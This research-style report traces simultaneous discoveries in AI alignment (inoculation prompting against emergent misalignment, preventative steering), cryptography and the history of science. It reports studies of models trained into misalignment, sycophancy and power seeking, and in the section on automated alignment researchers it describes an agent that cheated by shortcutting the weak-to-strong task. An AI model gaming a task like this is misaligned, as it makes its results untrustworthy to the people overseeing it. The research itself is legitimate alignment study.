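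In the kind of priority race Dan H warned about in 2023, each team would have had a reason to publish as soon as it heard of the other. The 2025 arrangement was more like the one in 1858, except that the two teams made it themselves. Readers also benefited because they had only one name to learn, whereas activation swapping had been given five in under three years.

The shared release date also obscures how far apart in time the two teams were, and neither has published a dated account of when it had the idea. A rule that gives credit to whoever came first would therefore be hard to apply here.

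### How independent the teams were

This pair counts as a case of contact because the two teams were in touch before publication, but the announcement places that contact late in the research. The teams also seem to have had different reasons for expecting the method to work. Tan's team wanted to teach a model one trait from data that shows several. According to a comment from a member of Wichers's team, that team originally reasoned that a model told to cheat in training is still following instructions when it cheats, so it does not learn to ignore them. The commenter later doubted this theory and thought the prompt worked by making the model behave worse than the training data, so that training had nothing bad to reinforce.

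Tan and colleagues thank Samuel Marks, who advised Wichers's project and co-wrote its paper, for feedback and discussions, which is some evidence against independent discovery. They don't say whether these came before or after the groups discovered the overlap.

A control in Betley's paper on emergent misalignment is a likely common precursor. In it, the user asks for insecure code for educational purposes. A model trained on these examples did not become broadly misaligned, even though the code was just as insecure. This is very close to inoculation prompting, since the responses stay the same and a changed prompt makes them appropriate. Tan and Niels Warncke co-wrote Betley's paper, so they certainly knew of the finding, and their later paper with Woodruff treats the educational framing as a kind of inoculation. Wichers and colleagues cite Betley's paper as showing that inoculation prevents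 emergent misalignment. Neither team says the finding prompted its project.

Both papers describe a third project, led by Ariana Azarbal, as concurrent work. Her team applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its own answers, and used different prompts when the model wrote an answer and when it learned from it. But Azarbal and Victor Gillioz are also authors of the Wichers paper, which credits them with advising on ideas and experiments, and Wichers is an author of Azarbal's. Under the rule used for the earlier cases, teams that share members don't count as independent, so the three papers contain at most two independent discoveries.

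Preventative steering, which Runjin Chen and colleagues had published in the summer of 2025, applies the same idea to a model's activations. They calculated a persona vector, a steering vector for a character trait such as sycophancy, and added it during fine-tuning. Suppose fitting the training data requires moving an activation three units along the sycophancy direction. If the researcher supplies the three units, training doesn't have to build them into the weights, and they disappear when the researcher removes the vector. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) similarly describes the step as relieving the model of the need to shift in that direction.

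The joint announcement calls preventative steering "a steering-based variant of inoculation prompting", although preventative steering came first. Tan and colleagues also credit Chen's paper with finding that "preventative prompting" could in principle address problems such as hallucination. Henry Sleight, an adviser on the Wichers paper, also co-wrote Chen's paper. So the general idea of pushing a model towards a bad trait during training, to stop it learning the trait, had already been published by October. The two October teams developed it for prompts, in much more detail and in more settings.

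### What the researchers had trained in

The academic degrees of both teams' members are unconfirmed. Tan was at University College London and the Center on Long-Term Risk, a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Most of his co-authors were also at the Center, and one was at the UK AI Security Institute. The paper by Wichers and colleagues lists Wichers and Ebtekar as Anthropic Fellows and five others as scholars of MATS, a programme that trains new alignment researchers. The remaining authors were at Anthropic, Redwood Research and Constellation, an AI safety research centre.

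The name "inoculation prompting" comes from medicine, and Tan and colleagues cite an encyclopedia of the sciences of learning for their term "selective learning", but the technique doesn't seem to come from either field. Both groups worked in AI alignment, so the case can't show whether people outside it would have found the method as quickly.

### A confound both teams shared

In February 2026 two of Tan's co-authors, Riché and Warncke, criticised the evidence for the method, including their own. They argued in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* that a fixed training prompt can have an effect for a reason unrelated to its meaning. The model may learn to show everything it was taught only when that prompt is present, which they call conditionalization.

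Suppose a model trained on playful French answers replies in French 90% of the time and playfully 90% of the time. A researcher then repeats the training with one fixed sentence added to every prompt, tests the model without that sentence, and both figures fall to 30%. If she measures only playfulness, she will think the sentence has inoculated the model against it. The fall in French shows that the sentence became a trigger for both traits. Real inoculation would reduce playfulness and leave the French mostly unchanged.

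A second team's agreement adds less evidence than it seems to, because both teams trained with an added instruction and tested without it. If conditionalization lowers the unwanted trait in any experiment of this design, both teams would have got a positive result whether or not inoculation does anything more. The second result therefore doesn't help distinguish the two explanations. Multiple discovery protects against one team's mistakes, such as a bug in its code, but not against a flaw in a design that both teams use.

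Tan's placebo prompt and Wichers's unrelated instructions are the right kind of control, because a meaningless sentence can act as a switch but cannot inoculate. In both papers, these prompts did worse than the inoculation prompts. Wichers and colleagues also measured the wanted skill in every setting. It was still unclear how well these controls would work in other settings.

Riché and Warncke replicated and extended seven setups, four from Tan's paper and three from Wichers's. They added irrelevant prompts, such as a statement that honey never spoils or a description of the model as a perfume designer called Elizabeth. In five of the seven setups, these prompts suppressed some traits moderately or strongly. In the Spanish and capitals setup, they made the traits spread further, and the Python setup was inconclusive. The real inoculation prompts reduced the wanted trait along with the unwanted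 one in six of the seven setups.

As a remedy, they tried thousands of rephrasings of the inoculation prompt, so that the model's behavior could not come to depend on one fixed sentence. In one setup this restored the wanted trait and mostly kept the unwanted one down. In most others the unwanted trait came back too, and with insecure code the protection against emergent misalignment vanished. These results are hard to interpret because rephrasing may weaken real inoculation as well as conditionalization.

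They also found a different problem with prompts that describe the training data exactly. If a prompt already makes the model write insecure code, and the data contains only insecure code, the model has almost nothing left to learn from training. It stays harmless because it has hardly changed, not because it has learned selectively.

Each point in the critique's charts comes from one training run, the models are small, and its authors could not properly reproduce two of Wichers's settings. In the Reddit setting, their untrained model scored about 0.32 for persuasion, compared with about 0.08 in the original. They conclude that the earlier results point in the right direction and that, when the method works well, the effect is mainly genuine inoculation. They could not say how much of the effect is conditionalization, because the share depends heavily on the setup.

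### Replies and later tests

One commenter reported similar results with irrelevant prompts in Azarbal's version of the method, but was surprised that the prompts had reduced misalignment while affecting the wanted trait less. One of the critique's authors suggested that the training data contained the wanted trait itself, whereas emergent misalignment was a side effect, which may be easier to suppress.

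*Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining*, a paper at the ICML conference, provided a partial answer. On three models with 6.9 billion parameters, strong inoculation cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%, and prompts that asked for the bad trait worked better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present at test time. If the models had only learned to misbehave when given the prompt, putting it back should have fully restored the misbehaviour.

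Other tests show that the training prompt acts partly as a switch for the misalignment. Tan and colleagues had already found that some system prompts brought the misalignment back. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt and got misaligned answers under several system prompts, including a benign one. The result with the benign prompt is stronger evidence, because the training prompt openly asks for malice.

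*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tied the bad behaviour to an invented token to better control when it appeared, but the behaviour again leaked. Adding "quarantine", an ordinary word of similar meaning, raised misalignment from 0.21 to 0.51 on familiar kinds of prompt and from 0.17 to 0.37 on unfamiliar ones.

*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) suggests why such prompts work. Prompts brought back the suppressed behaviour more strongly when their activations were more similar to those from the inoculated training examples, and this similarity predicted the effect better than similarity of wording did. The evidence is correlational and comes from two sizes of one model family.

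One proposed fix is to give the model clean examples with different prompts. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) paired the 5% of examples that were clean with varied harmless prompts and kept the inoculation prompt for the rest. This preserved more of the wanted trait and reduced leakage of the unwanted one on average across six setups.

A separate objection concerns the sycophancy result. Wichers and colleagues counted how often a model agreed with a wrong answer, but a model can stop agreeing without correcting the user. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* rebuilt the greatest-common-divisor task to rule out shortcuts and found that inoculation rarely led to a genuine correction. The wording of Tan's paper has also become more modest. In the October subtitle, eliciting traits in training "can suppress them at test-time", while in the ICLR conference version, *Inoculation Prompting*,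 it "can reduce trait expression".

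## Two teams using the same AI model, 2026

In July 2026 two teams of cryptographers gave the same open question to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. On 23 July they submitted proofs of the same result 3 hours and 18 minutes apart, and both teams credited the model with the core ideas. The case comes from cryptography, not alignment, but the people involved closely documented what they and the model each did. Alignment researchers have begun to run AI agents in a similar way, and those agents also tend to arrive at the same ideas.

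### The question and its answer

Nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Unclonable encryption uses this fact to try to stop an interceptor from splitting an encrypted message into two parts that both reveal it once the key is out. Researchers test a scheme with a game. A cloner takes the encrypted form of one bit, 0 or 1, and divides it however she likes between Bob and Charlie, who cannot talk to each other. Bob and Charlie then learn the key, and they win if both name the bit. They can always win half the time, because the cloner can give Bob the whole message and let Charlie guess. A good scheme stops them from doing noticeably better. Until July, every known scheme ran too slowly, needed quantum keys or idealised assumptions, or left Bob and Charlie an advantage that shrank only slowly.

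In the new scheme, the key is a string of n letters chosen from I, X, Y and Z, excluding the string of all I's. X, Y and Z are three ways of measuring a qubit, the quantum counterpart of a bit, and each gives +1 or −1. I means that the qubit is not measured. To send a 0, the sender prepares n qubits at random, subject to the condition that the results of the key's measurements multiply to +1. For a 1, they must multiply to −1. With the key XIZ, the sender could encode a 1 by preparing a first qubit that gives +1 under X and a third that gives −1 under Z. An interceptor without the key doesn't know which measurements to make, and the wrong measurement destroys the result that the right one would have given.

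Ragavan (2026), in *Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates*, proved that Bob and Charlie's chance of winning is at most

½ + ½√(2ⁿ / (4ⁿ − 1))

With 20 qubits, that is about 50.05%.

### Two ways of using the model

Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, had tried and failed to solve the problem a couple of years earlier. According to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, he and Amit Sahai of UCLA both heard it raised again in early July, in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley. Sahai worked on it with Prabhanjan Ananth of the University of California, Santa Barbara (UCSB). Neither team knew of the other, according to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*.

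Ragavan ran the model's agents in two-hour stretches and redirected them between runs. He asked them to try a range of approaches, and they settled on the scheme with the letter strings. In the first few rounds they proved only that the adversaries' chance stayed below some constant well above one half, mostly with an elaborate technique called sum-of-squares. Ragavan pushed them towards simpler bounds on the size of matrices, and in the sixth round they found a complete proof. Ananth and Sahai instead used a system built at UCLA that helps AI models propose and criticise solutions.

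Yao-Ting Lin, a doctoral student of Ananth's and a friend of Ragavan's, noticed the overlap when Ragavan sent him his proof. Lin was in a meeting with Ananth at the time, hearing about the other proof. He put the authors in touch before either paper was public, and they later merged their work as Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai (2026), in *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption*. The merged version cites papers from August, so the merger took at least a few weeks. According to its statement on AI use, the authors used AI for the approach, the proof, the writing and the checking, but not for asking the research question.

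Which team was first depends on the archive. Ananth and Sahai submitted their paper at 10:35 a.m. California time, before Ragavan, to the preprint server that both teams used that day. But the Cryptology ePrint Archive, where cryptographers also post their work, received Ragavan's paper on 23 July and the paper that now carries all three names on 24 July.

### How closely the two proofs matched

Ragavan describes the other team's construction and proof as "essentially identical" to his. The sets of keys differed a little, since Ananth and Sahai used only strings that begin with X or Y, which makes their bound slightly weaker. The proofs also share an unusual structure. Both start by bounding a quantity that combines Bob's and Charlie's individual success. This is not enough, because if the cloner flips a coin to decide who gets the message and the other person guesses, each of them is right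 75% of the time, but both are right only 50% of the time. Both proofs therefore give more weight to the cases where Bob and Charlie agree, the only ones they can win.

Ragavan found one substantive difference, in the proof of a lemma. His version uses the pattern of which measurements disturb one another, while Ananth and Sahai's uses the fact that the matrices for different measurements are at right angles. The merged paper includes both proofs. The steering methods of Turner's and Li's teams were much less alike.

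### A scheme already in print

Just before posting, Ananth remembered that he had seen the model's first construction before. Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa and several collaborators had published essentially the same one earlier in the year. In Broadbent's version, any two measurements in the set of keys must disturb each other, and few strings satisfy that condition. Botteron, Designolle and Fawzi (2026), in *Pauli Encodings & Unclonable Encryption*, proved that with K keys the adversaries can always win the related game used in the security proofs with probability at least ½ + 1/(2√K). With 100 keys, that is 55%. Strong security therefore required dropping the condition, which Broadbent thought was, in hindsight, "an obvious thing to look into".

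Botteron and his co-authors had already dropped it. They had the general scheme from May, before the talk, and it included the full set of keys that Ragavan used. They did some of the research in discussions with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5, but the idea of generalising the scheme was their own. They could prove only partial security:

½ + d√(2ⁿ) / (2√K)

This is Ragavan's bound with an extra factor d, which measures how large a quantum system Bob and Charlie may each hold. With 20 qubits and all the keys, the bound reaches 100% once Bob and Charlie can hold ten qubits each, so it no longer rules anything out.

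A third team reached the construction without GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, so it was clearly ready to be discovered. The evidence that the proof was also ready is weaker, because only the two teams using that model found it. Botteron's team might have removed the factor d within months, or not at all. The field was crowded. *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2026) lists four concurrent papers by other groups on closely related questions.

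### Independence when the model is shared

The two teams had different members and worked differently, and there is no sign that they were in contact before both had submitted. They had the talk in common, so of the four degrees of independence, "common precursor" fits best. Broadbent's scheme may have been another precursor, but it is not established whether the model had encountered it in training or found it by searching.

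That label misses the most important link, because the four degrees only describe connections between people. If the same human expert had given both teams the construction and the proof, they would count as sharing a member, and the two papers might be one discovery published twice. The model's conversations with the two teams were separate, so, unlike with a human expert, nothing from one project could leak into the other. The model is more like an expert who answers the same question twice and doesn't remember the first time. Her second answer shows that she can reliably find the answer, but it is little evidence of whether anyone else would.

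When researchers use the same AI model, near-simultaneous discoveries don't necessarily show that any of them were close to a solution on their own. Suppose ten groups hear about a problem, all have the same model, and the model solves the problem in half of all serious attempts. About five groups will then have a proof within weeks, even if no person was close to finding one. The number of discoverers depends on how many people tried the model, and the date depends on when the company released it. Ananth had prepared himself for a coincidence because "everybody has access to it", and he says trying GPT is now the first thing researchers do with an open problem.

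A shared model can also lead two teams into the same mistake, much as a shared experimental design could mislead both inoculation prompting teams. In mathematics, a computer can catch such mistakes by checking the proof, but alignment experiments have no equivalent check. Both teams' mathematical results now have versions in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. OpenAI's models wrote that code too, but the checker doesn't depend on them. The Lean code covers correctness and security, but not the claim that the scheme runs efficiently.

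### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

In alignment, the clearest evidence that copies of one model converge comes from Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026). Anthropic gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a place to run experiments, a shared forum and a server that scored their ideas. Their task was weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weak model trains a stronger one, as a stand-in for people training AI systems smarter than themselves. The score is the share of the possible improvement over the weak model that the strong model achieves. If the weak model gets 60% of answers right and the strong one gets 75%, but could have reached 80% with perfect training, the score is 15/20, or 0.75.

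Two human researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier research and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, or 800 hours of combined work by all nine. Their best method also scored 0.94 on maths problems and 0.47 on coding, neither of which they had worked on. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it tried the method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, but it tested only that one idea there. The agents also tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and told the strong model to pick it without consulting the teacher.

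Anthropic gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the training data, to keep the agents from pursuing near-identical ideas. Without these starting points, all the agents quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, though they still scored almost three times as high as the human researchers. Some of this convergence may come from the agents reading each other's findings on the forum rather than from their shared model.

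### Ten alignment failures and 28 human researchers

In August, a larger study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, including sycophancy, deception and power seeking. For each kind, five agents started from a shared survey of the literature and worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Every method had to train a model in about half an hour on one graphics processor without badly damaging its general abilities.

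For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical AI safety had up to eight hours each and submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But Chen and colleagues caution that this isn't a direct comparison, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, and picking the highest of many noisy scores overstates how good the method is.

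The agents tried 1,601 methods, but the methods for each failure varied little. On sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a paper from 2023. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Chen and colleagues attribute this lack of variety to "the dominant literature". Two groups of people who had read the same survey might also have converged, so the agents' agreement can't be attributed to the model alone.

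The convergence was not inevitable. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge rated novel enough, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking. The same judge scored the human ideas 36 and 41, no more novel than the agents' usual ones. In open-ended audits, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy.

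Different starting points helped in April, but giving five agents five different human ideas in August did not. The August agents could drop an idea that wasn't working, and their problems had well-known remedies. Either fact might explain the difference.

### How alike the ideas of different models are

Using a different company's model would not necessarily make a team independent. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) identified four to eight earlier works that had probably led to each of 11,683 published papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. They gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine language models from several developers and asked each model for a new idea. One of the nine, GPT-5.4-mini, then sorted the human and machine ideas by the kind of gap they addressed and the kind of method they used.

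Of the human ideas, 12.1% were attempts to connect separate lines of work, compared with 47.1% to 64.2% for the language models. Two human ideas drawn at random would both be of this kind about 1.5% of the time, compared with 22% to 41% of the time for two ideas from the same model. The models also proposed combining or unifying existing methods in 22.5% to 38.7% of cases, compared with 5.1% for humans.

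These figures measure kinds of idea. Two proposals to connect separate lines of work can have nothing else in common, so the study doesn't show how often two teams would end up with the same paper. The comparison also favours the humans somewhat, because their ideas had survived peer review, while the models' ideas were first attempts from a few abstracts. Judged one at a time, the models' ideas could score well. Those from Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 2.60 out of 3 for identifying a precise bottleneck, compared with 2.56 for the human ideas.

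### Knowledge without training

A model trained on text from many fields can supply ideas that its user never studied. The final encryption proof uses matrix inequalities and a property of certain tables of +1s and −1s, and a team with no specialist in either could get both from the model. This makes it harder to argue that a discovery needed someone trained in a particular discipline, even if it needed ideas from that discipline.

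The July episode doesn't show that an outsider could have done the same work. Ananth and Sahai are established cryptographers, and Ragavan was already working on unclonable encryption. Ragavan's expertise led him to steer the agents away from sum-of-squares, and Ananth's let him recognise the published scheme. In the August study, people still had to choose the benchmarks that defined success.

Access is also unequal. Broadbent told Scientific American that she had "a lot of questions about haves and have-nots", and that AI can now do the kind of work she would normally give to graduate students. Ragavan is a graduate student, and the UK AI Security Institute's alignment project and the Simons Institute helped pay for his subscription to the model.

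## What studies of other sciences have found about simultaneous discovery

A few cases chosen because two teams overlapped cannot show how common this is. Sociologists have counted multiple discoveries for a century, and economists have more recently measured what the second team loses. Most of this work covers fields where results spread by letter or journal, so not all of it applies to machine learning.

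### Counting multiples

Before these counts, Francis Galton wrote in *English Men of Science* (1874) that few discoveries are wholly due to one man, and gave electric telegraphy and the discovery of Neptune as examples. Merton later pointed out that people, including Macaulay, Comte and Einstein, had kept rediscovering the idea itself without taking it any further.

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of inventions with more than one independent inventor. According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for parallel discoveries made between 1420 and 1901. AcaWiki's summary of their paper, *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, puts the total at 148. One entry was the electric railway, which at least six men claimed to have invented independently. Ogburn and Thomas suggested that this invention may have been inevitable once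 railways and electric motors existed.

Ogburn and Thomas's list of multiple discoveries has two weaknesses. The number of discoverers depends on how broadly an invention is defined. For example, the six men who each ran a train on electricity may have built quite different machines. The list also leaves out things invented only once, so it can't be used to estimate what share of inventions are multiples.

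Merton's collection, in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961), had 264 multiples. Two people or teams made the discovery in 179 of them, three in 51 and four in 17. The other 17 had five or more discoverers, and two of those had nine.

*Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post on Merton's work, quotes his view that singletons are "the residual cases" and that all discoveries are in principle multiples. On this view, many singletons are multiples cut short by a rival's publication. Merton's evidence was how much scientists worry about priority, since people who hurry to publish presumably believe that someone else is close. The historian John Hedley Brooke counts this among Merton's more plausible arguments, but a scientist's fear of a rival doesn't prove that the rival existed.

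The claim also seems hard to refute, since one can always say that an apparent singleton had rivals who gave up. Merton himself called it an "apparently incorrigible hypothesis", in a passage quoted in Whitty's *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014).

In 1963 Merton was more careful. He wrote that a discovery is inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody has identified well because we usually know who succeeded but not how many tried and failed. If funders cut the number of teams working on a problem to avoid duplication, they may get no solution for a long time. He also thought genius mattered. Others would eventually have made an exceptional scientist's many discoveries, but it would have taken a whole group of them.

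### The chance model

Multiples could arise by luck alone. In *Little Science, Big Science* (1963), the historian Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, 368 apples get no hand, 368 get one, 184 get two, 61 get three and 15 get four. The last three figures are close to Merton's counts of 179 double, 51 triple and 17 quadruple discoveries.

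The apples follow a Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when many people each have a small, separate chance of doing it. If the average number of discoverers per idea is μ, the chance that exactly k people find a given idea is

P(k) = μᵏe^(−μ) / k!

The psychologist Dean Simonton fitted a Poisson distribution to lists of multiples, which are discoveries made independently by two or more researchers, and found a mean of about 0.8 discoverers per idea. Eighty researchers who each have a 1% chance of finding an idea would give that average. In that case, nobody finds the idea 45% of the time, one researcher finds it 36% of the time, and two or more find it 19% of the time.

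This supports only part of Merton's claim. In the model, every idea is equally ripe and nobody gives up because a rival has published, yet about 65% of the ideas found are singletons. A singleton therefore needs no special explanation, because it may just be that only one person happened to find it. But nobody finds 45% of the ideas, so a discovery can be ripe without being inevitable.

The model fits small groups of discoverers well and large ones poorly. The table scales the model to Merton's 264 cases. Its last column is an invented example with the same mean of 0.8 discoverers per idea, in which one idea in 20 is popular and attracts 2.7 discoverers on average, while the others attract 0.7.

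| Discoverers | Merton's cases | Every idea has mean 0.8 | One idea in 20 is popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 179 | 199 | 182 |
| 3 | 51 | 53 | 54 |
| 4 | 17 | 11 | 17 |
| 5 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| 6 or more | 11 | 0 | 4 |

Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, found the same excess of large groups in Merton's list, in Simonton's list of 1,434 multiples, in 880 cases from an archive of protein structures and in 624 cases they identified from citation data. They conclude that multiple discoveries are not independent of one another.

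Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner argued in 1983 that discoveries are not independent events, because scientists hear about each other's work. Reports of a finished result make others stop, which should make large groups rarer, while rumours that a problem is solvable may draw more people in and make large groups more common. The excess of large groups cannot by itself show that news is responsible, because the model in the table's last column produces an excess without any contact between discoverers, simply because some ideas are more popular than others.

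The lists also cannot test the most interesting part of the model, because nobody can count the ideas that no one found. Six computer simulations started from the same chance mechanism and added complications such as communication between researchers. All six produced the same distribution of multiples but different numbers of undiscovered ideas. The 45% figure therefore follows from the model's assumptions, and the historical record cannot confirm it.

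### Finding multiples with citation data

Li, Lin and Wu tried to automate the slow work of compiling lists of simultaneous discoveries. They used the disruption index, which measures whether later papers cite a paper instead of the work it built on. If 60 later papers cite a paper but none of its references, 10 cite both, and 130 cite only the references, the index is (60 − 10) / 200, or 0.25. Li, Lin and Wu selected 12,564 papers that scored above 0.2 and had at least 100 citations. They treated papers with the same most-cited reference as candidates for a multiple discovery and had a language model identify the breakthroughs.

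*Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) objects that if one co-discoverer cites the other, the index treats the cited paper as earlier work, and every later paper that cites both lowers the score. In the example, if 40 of the 60 papers also cite the other discoverer, the index falls to (20 − 50) / 200, or −0.15, and the paper drops out of the sample. Machine learning papers often cite concurrent work, as both of the 2025 inoculation prompting papers did, so the index would tend to miss the pairs this report is about.

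The method also can't distinguish independent teams from teams in contact. Li, Lin and Wu give the double helix as an example, saying that Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling proposed it independently of James Watson and Francis Crick. But Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before they built their model, so this counts as contact under the rule used for the alignment cases.

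### Energy conservation

The best-known study of a single simultaneous discovery is Thomas Kuhn's 1959 paper on the conservation of energy, the principle that energy can change form but never appears or disappears. According to Kipnis (2008), Kuhn named twelve people who made the discovery between 1830 and 1850 and put them in three groups. One group, which included Robert Mayer, James Joule, Ludvig Colding and Hermann von Helmholtz, stated the principle in general form and backed it with numbers. A second group, which included Sadi Carnot, concluded that heat and mechanical work can be exchanged at a fixed rate. The third, which included Michael Faraday and the chemist Justus von Liebig, described nature as a single force that takes many forms.

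Mayer was a physician, Joule a brewer, Colding an engineer, and Helmholtz had trained as a doctor, so discovering energy conservation did not require a particular profession, at least for the principle as a whole. Their methods also differed. Skulls in the Stars' *John Tyndall rescues Julius Mayer, 1862* (2023) describes how Mayer calculated the amount of work equivalent to a given amount of heat from other people's published data, while Joule made his own measurements.

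Kuhn doubted that the twelve had found the same thing. In a passage Whitty quotes, he described instead "the rapid and often disorderly emergence" of the elements from which others would soon put the theory together. If he was right, the case is weaker evidence about training than it seems. A theory that both a brewer and a physician could reach would require neither trade. But if each man reached only the part that his own work had prepared him for, the full theory may have required several kinds of training.

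Bowler and Morus (2020) list three factors that Kuhn thought had prepared the people who independently discovered energy conservation: a concern with engines, the availability of processes that convert one kind of force into another, and a philosophy of nature centered on finding unity among forces. The third factor has held up least well. The historian Kenneth Caneva found no compelling evidence that it played a significant part in Mayer's or Colding's work.

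Sources also disagree about whether the discoveries were independent. Linda Hall Library's *Julius Robert von Mayer* (2023) says the scientists of the 1840s reached the principle "quite independently", and Skulls in the Stars describes Mayer's work as little noticed. But *Kuhn Revisited*, a paper for a history of science conference in July 2026, expands the list from twelve people to twenty and argues that nearly all of them had contact with some of the others or knew their relevant work. It also argues that Mayer's publications of 1842 and 1845 were much better known than historians had thought. It traces both Mayer's and Helmholtz's interest to a confused argument of Liebig's about how living bodies produce heat, which would explain why two doctors took up a problem in physics.

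Historians took more than sixty years to reach this point with some of the best-studied scientists of the century. The alignment teams' contacts are much more recent, but few people have investigated them, and they left fewer letters.

### Discoveries set off by one idea

In mathematics it is easier to tell whether two people found the same thing, because they can prove the same theorem. Whitty collected many such cases and found that an earlier "unlocking idea" often led to them. In 1926 Bartel van der Waerden made a conjecture about permanents, which are numbers calculated from square tables of figures. Georgy Egorychev and Dmitry Falikman each proved it around 1980, about twenty years after two other mathematicians proved a weaker version. Both proofs used the same inequality from geometry. In 2013 Yitang Zhang and James Maynard made separate advances on gaps between prime numbers, after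 a breakthrough by three others in 2005. Around 2003, three independent proofs of one result in algebra all relied on the same 70-page classification from 1987.

In these cases the shared precursor was published and anyone who had read it could attempt the last step, as with Conjecture's 2022 report and the two sparse autoencoder papers. The last step can still take decades. Bernhard Riemann set out a plan for proving the prime number theorem in 1859, and the two simultaneous proofs came in 1896.

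Whitty also suggests that "big machinery", meaning results so long and technical that few people can use them, makes multiples less likely. Two groups published the same conjecture about colouring graphs in about 1977. When a proof came in 1998, it relied on methods that only a small, closely connected group had mastered, and Whitty thinks a second proof that year was very unlikely. By contrast, Turner's team could make a steering vector from two prompts without any training. On Whitty's reasoning, alignment methods that need little computation should have more discoverers than those that need a large company's computers.

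People in quite different professions have rediscovered some of the same mathematical results. Johannes Kepler classified a family of tiling patterns in 1619, and the mathematician Duncan Sommerville and the entomologist Alfredo Andreini rediscovered the classification in 1905 and 1907. *Re-inventing Willis* traces the branching process, a model of family trees and chain reactions that first appeared in the 1840s. It lists six rediscoveries between 1873 and 1944, by people including Galton, the statistician Ronald Fisher and the chemist Paul Flory. Researchers who do not read each other's fields can evidently keep finding the same thing for a century. These rediscoveries are good evidence that the model did not depend on any single discipline. They are better evidence than most simultaneous discoveries provide, because it is more believable that researchers in distant fields did not know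 of the earlier work.

### What the second team loses

Recent studies also use multiples to examine what happens to two teams that make the same discovery. Michaël Bikard, who studies innovation, compared "twins", papers by different teams that report the same discovery. He identified them by looking for papers that other scientists cite together, as researchers tend to do when they regard two papers as equal sources for a claim. In *Made in Academia* (2018), he looked at discoveries made by both a university team and a company team and counted how often later patents cited each paper. Inventors were 23% less likely to cite the university paper than its industry twin. Since both papers reported the same discovery, the gap can't come from one idea being better, though the papers may have presented it differently.

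In *Scooped!* (2025), Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins. These researchers deposit each structure in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it confidential for a while. The records therefore show when two teams had finished the same protein before either result was public. Compared with the teams that came first, the scooped teams were 2.5% less likely to publish at all and 18% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal, and their papers received about 20% fewer citations. The effect on careers was modest.

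These losses are smaller than talk of winners and losers usually suggests. But the scooped teams had already deposited a structure when their rivals beat them. The archive has no record of teams that abandoned a project halfway after reading a rival's paper, and those teams would have lost much more.

### What carries over to machine learning

There is no good count of simultaneous discoveries in machine learning. A short forum post, *Is machine learning in a period of multiple discovery?*, describes an impression that they have become common in the field, and compares researchers to a hungry crowd picking the nearest fruit. The author had no empirical evidence for this, and a plot of Wikipedia's list of multiple discoveries was inconclusive.

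The chance model suggests that crowding makes multiples more common. If the average number of discoverers per idea rises from 0.8 to 2, the share of found ideas that are multiples rises from about 35% to 69%. But a bigger field also generates more ideas to work on, so the average may not rise as quickly as the number of researchers.

Fast publication makes it less likely that two teams both publish the same discovery. Suppose two teams finish the same project at random times within one year, and the slower team gives up if it hears of the other's result before finishing. If news takes six months to spread, both teams publish 75% of the time. If a preprint reaches everyone within a week, both publish only about 4% of the time. More realistically, a team within a month of finishing will publish anyway and call the other paper concurrent work, which raises the figure to about 16%.

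So Merton's multiples cut short may be especially common in machine learning, where outsiders see only the pairs that finished close together. This partly explains the short gaps in the alignment cases, such as the few weeks between the two sparse autoencoder papers. In the example, every recorded pair is less than a month apart, even though the two teams' finishing times differ by four months on average. A short gap still shows that the second team was nearly done, but it doesn't show how long the field would usually have waited for a second discoverer.

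Kuhn's doubt that the twelve pioneers of energy conservation all discovered the same thing applies almost unchanged to alignment methods, which are as hard to match as theories of energy. Papers from 2020 to 2022 used the same operation, swapping activations, to answer different questions, much as the pioneers reached different parts of one principle. Researchers have no similarity score for methods like the one biologists use to judge whether two proteins match.

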